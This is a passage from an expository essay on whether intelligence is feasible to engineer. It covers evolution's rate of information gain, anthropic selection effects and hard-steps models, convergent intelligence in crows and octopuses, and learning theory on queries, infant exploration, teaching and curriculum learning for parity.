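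In MacKay's model, each of G positions in the genome is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. With 10,000 positions, each good in a random half of the population, individuals have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If the less fit half die before breeding, the average among the survivors is about 40 higher. Sex shuffles the survivors' genes into new combinations, which restores most of the spread, so the next cull raises the average by nearly as much. Without sex, copies of the best existing genomes soon take over, and further progress depends on new mutations. The gain per generation is on the order of √G bits with sex and about one bit without it. Worden notes that for a genome with 10^8 bits of information, MacKay's rate would be up to 10,000 bits per generation.

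*The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) gives the same contrast and adds another, in how many genes a species can maintain while mutation constantly damages what selection has built. If each gene mutates once in 10,000 copies, an asexual species can maintain about 10,000 genes, and a sexual one up to 100 million.

Worden thinks MacKay's model has no bearing on real organisms because the effects of genes don't simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails, so fitness is closer to a product than a sum. But a product alone doesn't undermine the model, because MacKay's cull uses only the ranking of individuals, and ranking them by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, provided that no factor is zero. The result does break down if genes are useless except in particular combinations, because sex then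 breaks up the combinations as readily as it makes them. Parity is the extreme case, in which no partial combination improves fitness. So sex speeds up the search where selection was already making progress, but does little where partial solutions bring no advantage.

The two sides also measure different things. Worden counts observable features, while MacKay counts good positions in the genome. Biologists have not settled on a standard, and Peck (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, proposes another measure, based on how much organisms and their environments reveal about each other.

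Even the slow limit leaves enough time for evolution as a whole. At one bit per generation and one generation a year, 600 million years yield 600 million bits, about as many as the functional part of the human genome holds. The limit matters much more for recent changes. Worden considers the last two million years, when the human brain expanded greatly. At one bit per generation, the roughly 80,000 generations in that period could have added about 10 kilobytes for the entire body. He concludes that the human brain must contain very little new design information compared with what the mammalian brain already contained. At MacKay's highest rate, the same period would have been long enough to rewrite the functional genome completely, so Worden's conclusion would not follow.

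If Worden is right, most of what an engineer would need to reproduce is older than humanity and shared with many other animals. Even a small addition could have been hard to find, since 10 kilobytes can easily hold a 100-bit secret. But either evolution found most of what it has added since then through guided search, or it added very little.

### Planets where nobody is there to ask

This assumes that evolution on Earth used a typical amount of computation to produce intelligent life. If only one in a million planets with Earth's resources does so, the expected computation needed is a million times what Earth used, or 10^47 FLOP based on Cotra's estimate. Anyone making the estimate would live on a planet where evolution succeeded, however rare success was.

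The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that engineers should be able to produce intelligence because blind evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom's central objection rests on a comparison of two hypotheses. Under the first, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life eventually produce it. Under the second, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10^1000 does. Every civilisation that evolved would find intelligence in its own past under either hypothesis, so it is unclear whether the fact that humans evolved favours the first.

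The answer depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if the coin lands heads, or a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the rooms.

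| | Before you see your room number | After you learn it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely |
| With self-indication | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

With self-sampling alone, the existence of humans doesn't favour easy evolution over hard. With self-indication, it favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000, because that many times more planets would have people like us if evolution were easy. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts this should still favour easy evolution even if biologists found evidence against it at odds of a trillion trillion to one. There is a limit to how easy it could be, because intelligence took 4.5 billion years to arise on our planet, and few observers would be in that position if it usually arose quickly.

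A defender of the existence argument who relied on self-indication alone would need no evidence about children, brains or fossils. The principle also implies certainty that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if one initially gives that any nonzero chance. Shulman and Bostrom report such consequences without rejecting the principle. It seems safer to ask what the evidence supports without it.

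Explaining luck by self-sampling also requires a universe with enough planets for the rare success to occur somewhere, because somebody has to exist to be sampled. The observable universe has roughly 10^22 stars. If each had a planet with Earth's budget, together they could cover a blind search of about 209 bits (see the table above). Odds of one in 10^1000 require a universe vastly larger than the part we can see. Some cosmological theories describe such a universe, perhaps an infinite one, so luck isn't ruled out, but its more extreme versions depend on the universe being that large.

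### Carter's hard steps

The timing of evolution can be used to test for luck while allowing for the selection effect. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. The time evolution takes to produce observers has no obvious connection to how long a star burns, so one would expect it to be either much shorter or much longer than the star's life. If it were much shorter, Carter reasoned, we should have appeared when Earth was young. He concluded that it is much longer, and that we are here because Earth was one of the few planets where observers evolved in time.

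In Robin Hanson's model, evolution has to pass a few hard steps in order, each of which would usually take longer than the planet remains habitable. In a passage Shulman and Bostrom quote, he compares this to having one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about the successes. In a typical success, the two easy locks take about as long as usual, while the other three take perhaps a quarter of an hour each. The same would be true of a lock that took a million years on average.

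On successful planets, hard steps should therefore be spread roughly evenly over the planet's history, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) gives the expected time of the last of n steps as nt/(n + 1), where t is how long the planet is habitable. Climate models suggest that Earth will become uninhabitable much sooner than Carter thought, after about 5.7 billion years in all. We appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through, which fits four steps.

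This limits the number of strokes of luck. Hanson calculated that if there had been seven, only about a fifth of the successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom infer that luck can't have sped up evolution at hundreds of points, and that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But the model doesn't limit how hard any step was. A step with odds of one in 10^1000 would leave the same record as one with odds of one in ten. The model also misses failures that happen early and fast. If most planets quickly evolve a nervous system that can never be extended to human level and that crowds out better ones, the few lucky planets will still have an ordinary-looking timetable.

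Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, challenge the model at its foundation. They take the five most popular candidates for hard steps:

- the origin of life
- photosynthesis that releases oxygen
- complex cells with a nucleus
- animals
- *Homo sapiens*

Each of these evolutionary steps appears to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. Mills and colleagues argue that a step may have happened more than once without the other occurrences leaving a trace, or that the first occurrence may have prevented others. Their example is the capture of a photosynthetic bacterium by a larger cell, which gave rise to all plants and which biologists long treated as unique. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing around 100 million years ago, and only three photosynthetic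 species of it are known. If it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would not know about this second capture.

Mills and colleagues also suggest a reason for the delay, which Carter couldn't think of. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live permanently anywhere, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, 9 per cent of Earth's history. We may have appeared late because there was too little oxygen earlier. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but they propose a test. If there are no hard steps, astronomers should find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many old Earth-like planets.

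Watson accepts part of this. He adds long delays to the model, such as the half-billion years between the first oxygen-producing bacteria and the rise of oxygen in the air. With 1.5 billion years of delay in total, the best fit falls from four hard steps to two or three. He still counts the origin of humans as a hard step, since he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. The wait for oxygen doesn't fully explain why one arose so late, because even on the timetable of Mills and colleagues, large animals had enough oxygen for 400 million years before a technological species appeared.

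Most of this dispute doesn't affect the existence argument. Luck matters to that argument only if evolution was lucky in finding the design of a mind. Photosynthesis and the complex cell may have been extremely unlikely, but engineers have electricity and don't have to repeat them.

### Crows and octopuses

A selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in other lineages. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation. If you start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent of planets with observers or on all of them, finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first, because people could have evolved without bats. Finding intelligence in our distant relatives is the same kind of evidence.

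There is a fair amount of evidence that intelligence evolved separately in several lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system, but octopuses have large brains, use tools and remember what they learn. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and may compare with the great apes. Mills and colleagues cite a survey of animal intelligence that found no higher human ability that lacked a precursor in another species.

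Several lineages on Earth evolved separately from worm-like ancestors into animals that remember, plan and make tools. This would be very unlikely if the change had required extraordinary luck. It is the best evidence that natural selection had a path to follow for much of the way, though that evidence has gaps at the beginning and the end.

All these animals inherited neurons from the same early ancestor, along with whatever else was in its genome. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use proteins and control genes already present in the common ancestor. Similarly, that ancestor might have had some obscure feature, found by extraordinary luck, that later made large brains possible. Octopuses, crows and humans would then all owe their intelligence to the same luck.

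No other living species has language or anything close to science. Slides by Shulman, published by the AI research institute MIRI, give three possibilities for this late stage of evolution. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from the level of a chimpanzee or crow, that step may be hard, or the common ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend. Crow intelligence might also be of a kind that doesn't lead to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare crows to chess programs, which beat people by methods that don't carry over to much else.

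The absence of a second talking species is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems. The first species to talk would also be the first to ask why no other does, and it may remove its competitors, as humans perhaps did with the Neanderthals. Nearly every civilisation would then find itself alone on its planet, however easy the last step was. The long wait for the first talking species is stronger evidence, because several lineages have had capable brains for at least tens of millions of years. If the last step were really easy, one of them would probably have taken it long before our ancestors did.

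### Guerzhoy's unlikely event

In Guerzhoy's dilemma, either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He doesn't accept that a possible selection effect makes such an event easier to believe, but he should. In a large enough universe, an event that is very unlikely on any one planet can be nearly certain to happen somewhere, and only the planet where it happens will have observers. A sceptic who assumes self-sampling can therefore believe that it happened on Earth without believing in a miracle.

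The sceptic needs evolution to have been lucky either in the first nervous systems or in the last few million years, which weakens the sceptic's case. Luck in the chemistry of early life doesn't help, and luck between the worm and the crow is hard to reconcile with the octopus, whose intelligence evolved separately. The last few million years are the more natural choice for anyone who thinks language is the hard part, and nothing in the fossil record rules them out. But few individuals lived in that period and, if Worden's limit holds, it had room for only about 10 kilobytes of change. The sceptic has to suppose that a crucial part of this change was a combination with no useful intermediate stages, and so far nobody has identified one.

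If a sceptic can defend that position, we can't infer from evolution having produced people that a similar search would produce them again with a similar amount of searching. But engineers may not face the same odds. Evolution had no example to copy, whereas engineers can study several billion working brains and a complete record of the genome that builds them. Working out the design from this evidence may be difficult, but it is a different problem from guessing the design without it.

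## What exploring and asking add

Natural selection and the learners in most hardness proofs work with whatever situations arise, but a child can also choose what to investigate. She can push a cup towards the edge of the table to see when it falls, turn a toy over, or ask what something is called. Learning theorists call it a membership query when a learner picks a case and gets the right answer for it. Some problems that seem infeasible to learn from random examples become easy with such queries.

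### Choosing the next example

Suppose a cup falls once more than a certain share of its base sticks out over a table's edge, and a child wants to find this threshold. If she sees cups in random positions, she learns only that the threshold lies between the furthest cup that stayed and the nearest one that fell. After m cups this gap is on the order of 1/m, so finding the threshold to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε cups. If she places the cups herself, she can start halfway and keep trying the middle of the remaining gap. Each trial halves the gap, so about log₂(1/ε) trials are enough. For ε = 0.001, she needs ten cups instead of about a thousand.

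Most of the random cups are wasted because they land where the child could already predict the result. A yes-or-no answer gives one bit of information on average if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less otherwise. Choosing which question to ask therefore helps little when no question divides the possibilities evenly. For example, a four-digit bicycle lock has 10,000 combinations, and each wrong attempt rules out only one, however carefully the thief chooses it.

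Parity is much easier to learn by asking. With four-bit strings, the learner can find out whether position 1 belongs to the hidden subset by asking for the label of 1000, which is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. For strings of 100 bits, 100 such questions, one for each position, reveal the whole subset.

As far as anyone knows, noise makes parity prohibitively slow to learn from random examples, but it is a minor problem when the learner can ask questions and each repetition of a question gets a fresh chance of a correct answer. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, a learner that asks each question 15 times and takes the majority answer will recover all 100 positions more than 99 times in 100, using 1,500 questions. If a repeated question always gets the same wrong answer, the learner can instead ask about a random string and then about the same string with position 1 flipped. The correct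 labels differ exactly when position 1 belongs to the subset. With a tenth of the labels wrong, such a pair gives the wrong result 18 per cent of the time, and the learner can correct for this by taking the majority result over many different strings.

Natural selection works only from averages, so it can't do this. An animal that changes one thing at a time could therefore learn a rule within its lifetime that evolution could not feasibly have put into its genome. It would need neither Gaussian elimination nor error-free examples.

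### Working out a machine from its answers

The best-known result about queries concerns finite automata, machines that have a fixed number of internal states and may change state with every input. One example is a toy with one button. It is silent at first, starts playing music at the second press and stops at the third, which returns it to its starting state. A switch on the back also resets it.

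In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that works out such machines with two kinds of question. A membership query asks what the toy does after a particular sequence of presses. An equivalence query proposes a complete description of the toy, and a teacher either accepts it or supplies a sequence for which it is wrong. L* records the answers in a table:

| Presses so far | Playing now? | Playing after one more press? |
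|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No |
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No |

It fills in this table as follows:

1. The learner tests zero presses and one press, and the toy is silent both times. It proposes a machine with a single state that never plays.
2. The teacher answers that the toy plays after two presses.
3. The learner now sees that zero presses and one press look the same but lead to different results after one more press, so they can't be the same state. It adds the right-hand column to tell them apart.
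4. The row for three presses matches the row for zero, so the third press must return the toy to its starting state. The learner proposes a machine with three states, and the teacher accepts it.

This took five membership queries and two equivalence queries. The table grows with more buttons and states, but not exponentially. Angluin proved that the running time is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the teacher's longest counterexample, as *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) explains.

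Kearns and Valiant proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that a fast method for learning every finite automaton from random examples could also break well-known public-key cryptosystems. The result holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, so unlike the Ingenia Theorem, it doesn't depend on a tight size limit. If those cryptosystems are secure, learning finite automata from random examples is infeasible, even though learning them by asking is feasible.

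This matters for the existence argument because the engineer in van Rooij and colleagues' theorem can collect as many samples of human behaviour as she likes but can't choose the situations they come from. The theorem doesn't cover an engineer or a child who runs experiments on people.

L* depends on a teacher who can check a complete theory, which nobody can do for a child. Engineers who use L* on real systems have the same problem. According to *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025), they replace membership queries with tests of the system and approximate equivalence queries by systematic testing. Random testing also works reasonably well. If a theory is wrong in at least 1 per cent of ordinary situations, about 460 random checks will expose a mistake 99 times in 100.

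Such checks can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a toy has two buttons and plays music only after one particular sequence of 20 presses. There are about a million such sequences, so a child who pressed buttons at random would probably never hear the music. L* would learn the toy quickly, but only because the teacher's counterexample contains the sequence. A child who never finds the sequence has an inaccurate theory of the toy, but its predictions are almost always right in practice.

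### Rules that questions don't reveal

Asking doesn't make everything learnable. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov proved that no fast method can learn to predict all logical formulas, even with membership queries, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, such as the difficulty of factoring certain large numbers. The same is true of unions and intersections of finite automata, although L* can learn any single automaton.

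Their proof uses an encryption scheme that remains secure when an attacker can have any message decrypted except the one he wants to read. A learner's queries are like the attacker's requests. If the rule to be learned contains the decryption procedure, asking about any number of other messages doesn't help the learner predict the next one.

These results are again about families of rules and distributions, and there is some reason to think that queries help more in a single fixed world. *On the Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* considers learners that must do nearly as well as the best rule in a class when no rule fits perfectly. Queries don't enlarge what such a learner can learn efficiently if it has to cope with every distribution of situations, but they can if it faces one particular distribution. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable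 Learning*, also observe that speed-ups from queries are most common when the distribution is fixed.

A distribution designed to frustrate the learner can make every naturally occurring case carry a kind of secret code, so that asking about invented cases yields uninformative answers. Everyday objects such as cups and tables carry no such code, which suggests that a child's questions can be useful. But this doesn't prove that questions make human cognition easy to learn.

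### Separating causes

Choosing what to try sometimes supplies information that no number of passive examples would contain. If two beads are always on a toy together when it plays, a child has to take one off to find out which is responsible, no matter how many times she has watched it play.

A learner that can intervene can also find a cause quickly among many candidates. Suppose a toy works at a grandmother's house but not at home, and 100 things differ between the two. A child who could change half of them at once, and then keep halving the set that makes the difference, would need seven tests to find one that matters. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, a learner restricted to averages may need on the order of 100^10, or 10^20, steps to learn a rule that depends on only ten of 100 conditions. The corresponding factor for a learner that can make queries is 2^10, about a thousand.

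Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, tested whether preschool children isolate causes without being told to. They measured the value of an action by how much it should reduce uncertainty:

Expected gain = H − Σ P(result) × H(after that result).

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about the causes. Suppose each of two beads has an even chance of working by itself, and a machine plays when both are on it. There are then three equally likely possibilities (the first bead works, the second does, or both do), so H is log₂3, or 1.58 bits. Putting both beads on again gives no information. Trying the first bead alone leaves two possibilities (1 bit) if the machine plays, which happens two times in three, and one (0 bits) if it doesn't. The expected gain is 1.58 − 2/3, or 0.92 bits. Trying the second bead alone as well removes any remaining uncertainty.

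In the first experiment, 60 children with an average age of four and a half saw a machine that played when the experimenter put certain beads on it. For some children all four of the training beads worked, and for the others only two did. The experimenter then showed them two new pairs of beads, one that could be pulled apart and one that was glued together. Both pairs made the machine play. The children then had a minute to do as they liked.

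| What the child had seen | Children who tested each bead separately |
|---|---|
| All the training beads worked | 1 of 20 |
| Half worked (the child will find that one new bead works) | 9 of 20 |
| Half worked (the child will find that both new beads work) | 10 of 20 |

In a second experiment, 40 more children got only the glued pair. Nine of the 20 who had reason to be unsure stood the pair on end so that only one bead touched the machine, then turned it over. Only one of the other 20 did. No one had shown the children how to do this, and the researchers hadn't thought of it until some children did it in a pilot study. The uncertain children didn't try a wider variety of actions, so they probably didn't find the informative one just by playing more.

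About half of the uncertain children still failed to run the test, and the task had only two candidate causes. Cook and colleagues cite research in which much older students struggled to design controlled experiments with more variables. Cook and colleagues' own results show that preschoolers can pick out an informative action when there are few to choose from, but the theoretical savings are largest when there are many.

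### What infants look at and handle

Before babies can run experiments, they can choose what to observe, mostly by looking. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of boxes that opened to reveal a toy or nothing. A statistical model estimated the probability of each outcome from the earlier ones, and calculated how surprising it was as −log₂ of that probability. The infants were more likely to look away when an outcome was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely at around 1.25 bits, a probability of about 42 per cent. The effect was small, but larger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes.

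That figure measures surprise, so although it is close to the one bit that an ideal yes-or-no question yields, the two are different quantities. Every toss of a fair coin carries one bit of surprise, but someone who watches a thousand tosses learns almost nothing more about the coin. An infant who simply preferred moderate surprise could therefore waste her time on coin tosses. Kidd and colleagues' results show that infants filter what they see, but not whether the filter helps them learn.

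*Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2015) provides more direct evidence on learning. It reports four experiments with 110 infants aged 11 months. Some infants saw a toy car roll down a ramp and stop at a wall, while others saw it apparently pass through the wall. Two other groups saw a hidden object either stay where it was or turn up somewhere else. The experimenter then taught all the infants that the object made a sound, such as a squeak. Infants who had seen an impossible event looked more at the right object when they later heard the sound, and the rest showed no sign of having learned it. The advantage didn't extend to a new object introduced just after the impossible event, so the surprise had not simply made the infants more alert.

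In the last experiment, infants could play with the object. Those who had seen it go through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float in mid-air tended to drop it. Both actions are sensible ways to test what the infants had seen. But each group had only ten infants, and the difference in dropping fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe another study that fits this pattern, in which Sim and Xu found that 13-month-olds spent longer reaching into a box of many-coloured balls after someone had apparently drawn a sample of only one colour from it. A 2025 article in the Lab for Child Development's publication list, *Surprise-Induced Learning*, reports that infants also learn better after someone violates a social expectation. However, the bodily signs of surprise can be hard to detect. In *No clear evidence for a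 domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of 21 infants during four types of unexpected event and found no clear response across them.

An infant who concentrates on an impossible object is doing something like L* after a counterexample, because both direct their next tests at the place where the theory failed. But experimenters used tricks to produce the infants' counterexamples. Outside the experiments, walls do stop cars, so a child's correct expectations about solid objects will seldom lead her to anything new, and she learns more from expectations that are partly wrong.

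Toddlers also control what they see by handling things. In *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers' Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception*, Pereira, Endejan and Smith (2026) put head cameras on 90 children aged 12 to 38 months and gave them simple objects one at a time. In 37 per cent of 3,664 images, the child held the object with its longest axis nearly at right angles to her line of sight, showing its full length, compared with 17 per cent expected from random orientations. Pereira and colleagues suggest that such views make an object's three-dimensional shape easier to work out, and that children may need less data because their own behaviour structures the data better.

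They haven't yet tested that suggestion. Two-handed grips were associated with the favoured view, so the children may have been holding the objects partly in whatever way was comfortable. But *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (2017) cites an experiment in which the preference was stronger for objects inside transparent spheres, which are equally easy to hold in any orientation, so comfort is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

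### Giving one learner's choices to another

A computer model can show whether such choices make the data better. In *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 38 toddlers playing with 24 toys for about 15 minutes each, and measurements of where they looked. They trained networks on small patches of the video, much as the networks in the virtual chick chamber were trained, and measured how well the networks could tell the toys apart.

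| Part of the toddler's view used for training | Toys recognised |
|---|---|
| Patches where the toddler was looking | 86.3% |
| Patches at the centre of the view | 83.8% |
| A wide area around the centre | 78.4% |
| Patches at random points | 73.6% |

Training on random patches is clearly worse, but following the toddler's eyes is only 2.5 points better than following her head. Toddlers' recordings also worked slightly better for training than their parents', apparently because toddlers look longer at what they are holding. Even the random patches come from scenes the toddler chose by turning her head and picking up toys, so the comparison probably understates what her choices contribute.

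The networks made none of these choices themselves but got the benefit from a recording, as theory would predict. A second learner that starts with the same knowledge as the child and receives all the trials and results from her ten cups can locate the threshold as well as she can, because the information is in the data. A learner gains from choosing for itself only if its gaps in knowledge differ from those of whoever chose.

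Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning*, tested whether 75 infants aged 20 to 23 months learned more names when they chose which ones to hear. One group saw four unfamiliar objects on a screen and heard an object's name whenever they looked at it for 0.7 seconds. Each infant in a second group heard the sequence of names chosen by an infant in the first, and a third group heard names in random order. The groups learned an average of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.4 names respectively. The data were about eight times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. This is fairly strong evidence of no difference, but it falls short of the factor of ten that the researchers had set in advance.

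This counts against the idea that curiosity always improves learning, but it provides little evidence about the large savings in the theory. The names were arbitrary, so hearing one gave no clue to the others, and no order of questions could have reduced the number of names to be learned. All three groups also heard roughly the same number of namings. A fairer test of the theory would use something like the cup's threshold, where each answer can make many later questions unnecessary.

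Earlier studies of word learning had mixed results. Bazhydai and colleagues cite work in which infants remembered more about objects they had pointed to, and in which 30-month-olds learned more names from categories that interested them. They also cite a touch-screen study of two- and three-year-olds that found no benefit from letting them choose, and an inconclusive study of children aged three to eight. Pointing at something may help because the child is ready to learn about it, but that advantage is much smaller than the difference between ten examples and a thousand.

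### How well the world answers

A child can get good answers to simple physical questions by trying things. A dropped spoon falls at once, and she can drop it again if she wasn't watching. Errors usually differ from one attempt to the next, so repetition averages them out. Pereira and colleagues cite estimates that toddlers handle objects for a third to a half of their waking time. If that held for all of a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours, and she did something informative every ten seconds while handling objects, she would have made two to three million tests. That is far fewer than the 10^14 bytes that may have passed through her optic nerves, but she would have learned things from some of the tests that she could not have learned from many hours of watching.

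The world is also a more limited source of answers than the one in the theory. A membership query can be about any case, while a child can try only what she can reach, lift and risk breaking. L* starts every test from the same state, but a child can't always undo what has changed, such as when an ice cream has melted. Children also choose tests much less well than the best algorithm would. Small studies with few options show that infants and preschoolers have a useful bias towards informative things, but they show nothing like a systematic search through a hundred possible causes.

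By asking people, a child can learn things that she can't learn by handling objects. One question is enough to learn a name or, for a blind child, a colour. Grammar is harder to ask about. To use L* on English, a child would need someone to tell her reliably whether any string of words she made up was a sentence. If she asks "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?", an adult may simply answer that the dog has just been fed. So when a child learns to form questions, she is still much closer to a learner with random examples than she is when she learns about a cup by pushing it off the table.

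## What teaching and ordered lessons add

To ask about grammar, a child would have to know which sentences to ask about. Someone who already knows the rule can choose the examples for her. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, worked out how much a helpful choice can save. They call a list of labelled examples a teaching sequence for a rule if no other rule in the hypothesis class fits all of them. The teaching dimension of a class C is the length of the lesson that its most awkward rule requires:

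TD(C) = max over all rules c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c).

A cup falls when too much of its base sticks out over the edge of a table. If there are 1,000 positions to try, a teacher needs to show only two of them, the furthest position where the cup stays and the next one out, where it falls. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) uses a similar threshold to show that even a learner who picks her own examples needs more of them than one who is taught.

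| What there is to learn | Random examples | Learner picks | Teacher picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the cup falls, among 1,000 positions | about 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| The combination of a four-digit lock | about 10,000 | up to 10,000 | 1 |
| That the lock is broken and never opens | about 98,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The hidden subset in error-free parity on 100 bits | slightly more than 100 | 100 | 100 |

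A learner who asks questions can't be sure of finishing with fewer examples than the best teacher would use, because a teacher could present the same questions and answers as examples.

For error-free parity, a teacher saves almost no examples, because 100 unknowns still need 100 independent equations, and that many are enough. The rule for whether two parity rules disagree on a string is itself a parity rule, and Goldman and Kearns prove that in any class with this property, an example that eliminates one wrong rule eliminates at least half of them. A teacher can save computation, however. If she repeatedly shows the strings that a learner would otherwise have to ask about, the learner can solve noisy parity without a search.

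Some rules can't be taught with a short lesson. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved that teaching formulas of moderate length, built only from "and" and "or", can require exponentially many examples. Planning a lesson can also be hard. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest one is NP-hard in general, although a simple greedy method finds one whose length is within a logarithmic factor of the shortest.

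These figures assume that teacher and learner have no private code. With one, a single example could teach any parity rule. They could agree beforehand that the first string will have ones in exactly the hidden positions, so that 1011 stands for positions 1, 3 and 4. The label wouldn't matter, and the learner would have nothing to learn, since the teacher would simply have handed over the answer. Goldman and Kearns exclude such codes by requiring that the lesson work for every learner that picks a rule consistent with the examples. (A child who can talk does share a code with her teacher, who can just tell her the rule. The definition suits what she learns before that, including the language itself.)

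### When the learner knows that someone is helping

This requirement also rules out reasonable inferences from a teacher's choice of examples. If a helpful friend tries one combination on a lock, fails and hands it back, you would conclude that the lock is broken, because otherwise she would have shown you the combination that works. In *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) argue that such inferences require no private code, only the general assumption that each side is trying to keep the lesson short. Suppose a plant should flower exactly when it is warm and wet. Goldman and Kearns's learner needs four examples to learn this. Zilles and colleagues' learner needs only two, however many conditions there are. The examples are two warm, wet days on which the plant should flower, and they are opposite in every other respect. The learner infers that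 warmth and wetness matter, because a helpful teacher would otherwise have varied them too.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe the same kind of reasoning with probabilities:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is the rule, d is what the teacher shows, P(h) is the learner's prior, and α is how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. Each line depends on the other, so one solves them by alternating between them until the answers stop changing.

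For example, suppose that a toy has two buttons. Either only the left one squeaks or both do, and the learner initially finds these equally likely. The teacher demonstrates one working button, the left. The learner starts by assuming that the teacher picked a working button at random, then allows for the teacher's wish to help, and so on (with α = 1):

| Round | Chance of showing the left button if both work | Learner's confidence that only the left one works |
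|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 67% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 80% |
| 3 | 1/6 | 86% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 89% |

The confidence keeps rising towards certainty. If both buttons worked, a helpful teacher would have settled the matter by pressing the right one.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a game about rectangles hidden on a board. By Goldman and Kearns's standard, a rectangle on a grid takes six examples to teach. When students playing the teacher could mark only two points, they tended to put points inside the rectangle in its corners and points outside it near its edge. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not. So adults infer more from an example when they think someone chose it for them, but a careless teacher will mislead them.

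### Easy cases first

A teacher can also decide which examples come first. The clearest results are for neural networks that learn parity by gradient descent. When the strings are uniformly random, partly correct guesses give these networks as little guidance as they give natural selection. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, train the network first on strings that are nearly all zeros and then on uniformly random ones.

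Suppose the hidden subset is ten of 100 positions. If ones and zeros are equally common, the label is 1 half the time, whatever any single position contains. If only one bit in 20 is a one, the label is 1 for about 69 per cent of strings with a one in a given hidden position, but for only about 33 per cent of those with a one in a given irrelevant position. A few thousand strings are enough to pick out the hidden positions, even if a tenth of the labels are wrong. The network still needs the second stage, because it has been trained on very few strings with many ones and tends to get those wrong.

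Cornacchia and Mossel prove that a network trained with such a two-stage curriculum can learn a parity of any even number k of the d positions in time polynomial in d, with an exponent that doesn't depend on k. Gradient methods of limited precision that use only uniform examples need time that grows like d raised to a multiple of k. The two cases differ in more than the order of examples, because the curriculum also supplies sparse strings that a uniform sample would almost never contain.

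Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi's *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) removes this difference by giving both learners the same mixture of sparse and ordinary strings. A network needs on the order of d updates if the sparse strings come first, and at least on the order of d² if the order is random. For 100 positions, that is roughly 100 updates against 10,000. This reduction is useful, but much smaller than one that makes an infeasible task feasible. The proof also assumes that sparse strings are extremely rare, fewer than one in d⁴. For 100 positions, someone would have to sort through about ten billion strings to find 100 sparse ones, though the sorting takes no expertise because anyone can count ones without knowing the hidden subset. The paper's experiments suggest that order also helps under less extreme conditions.

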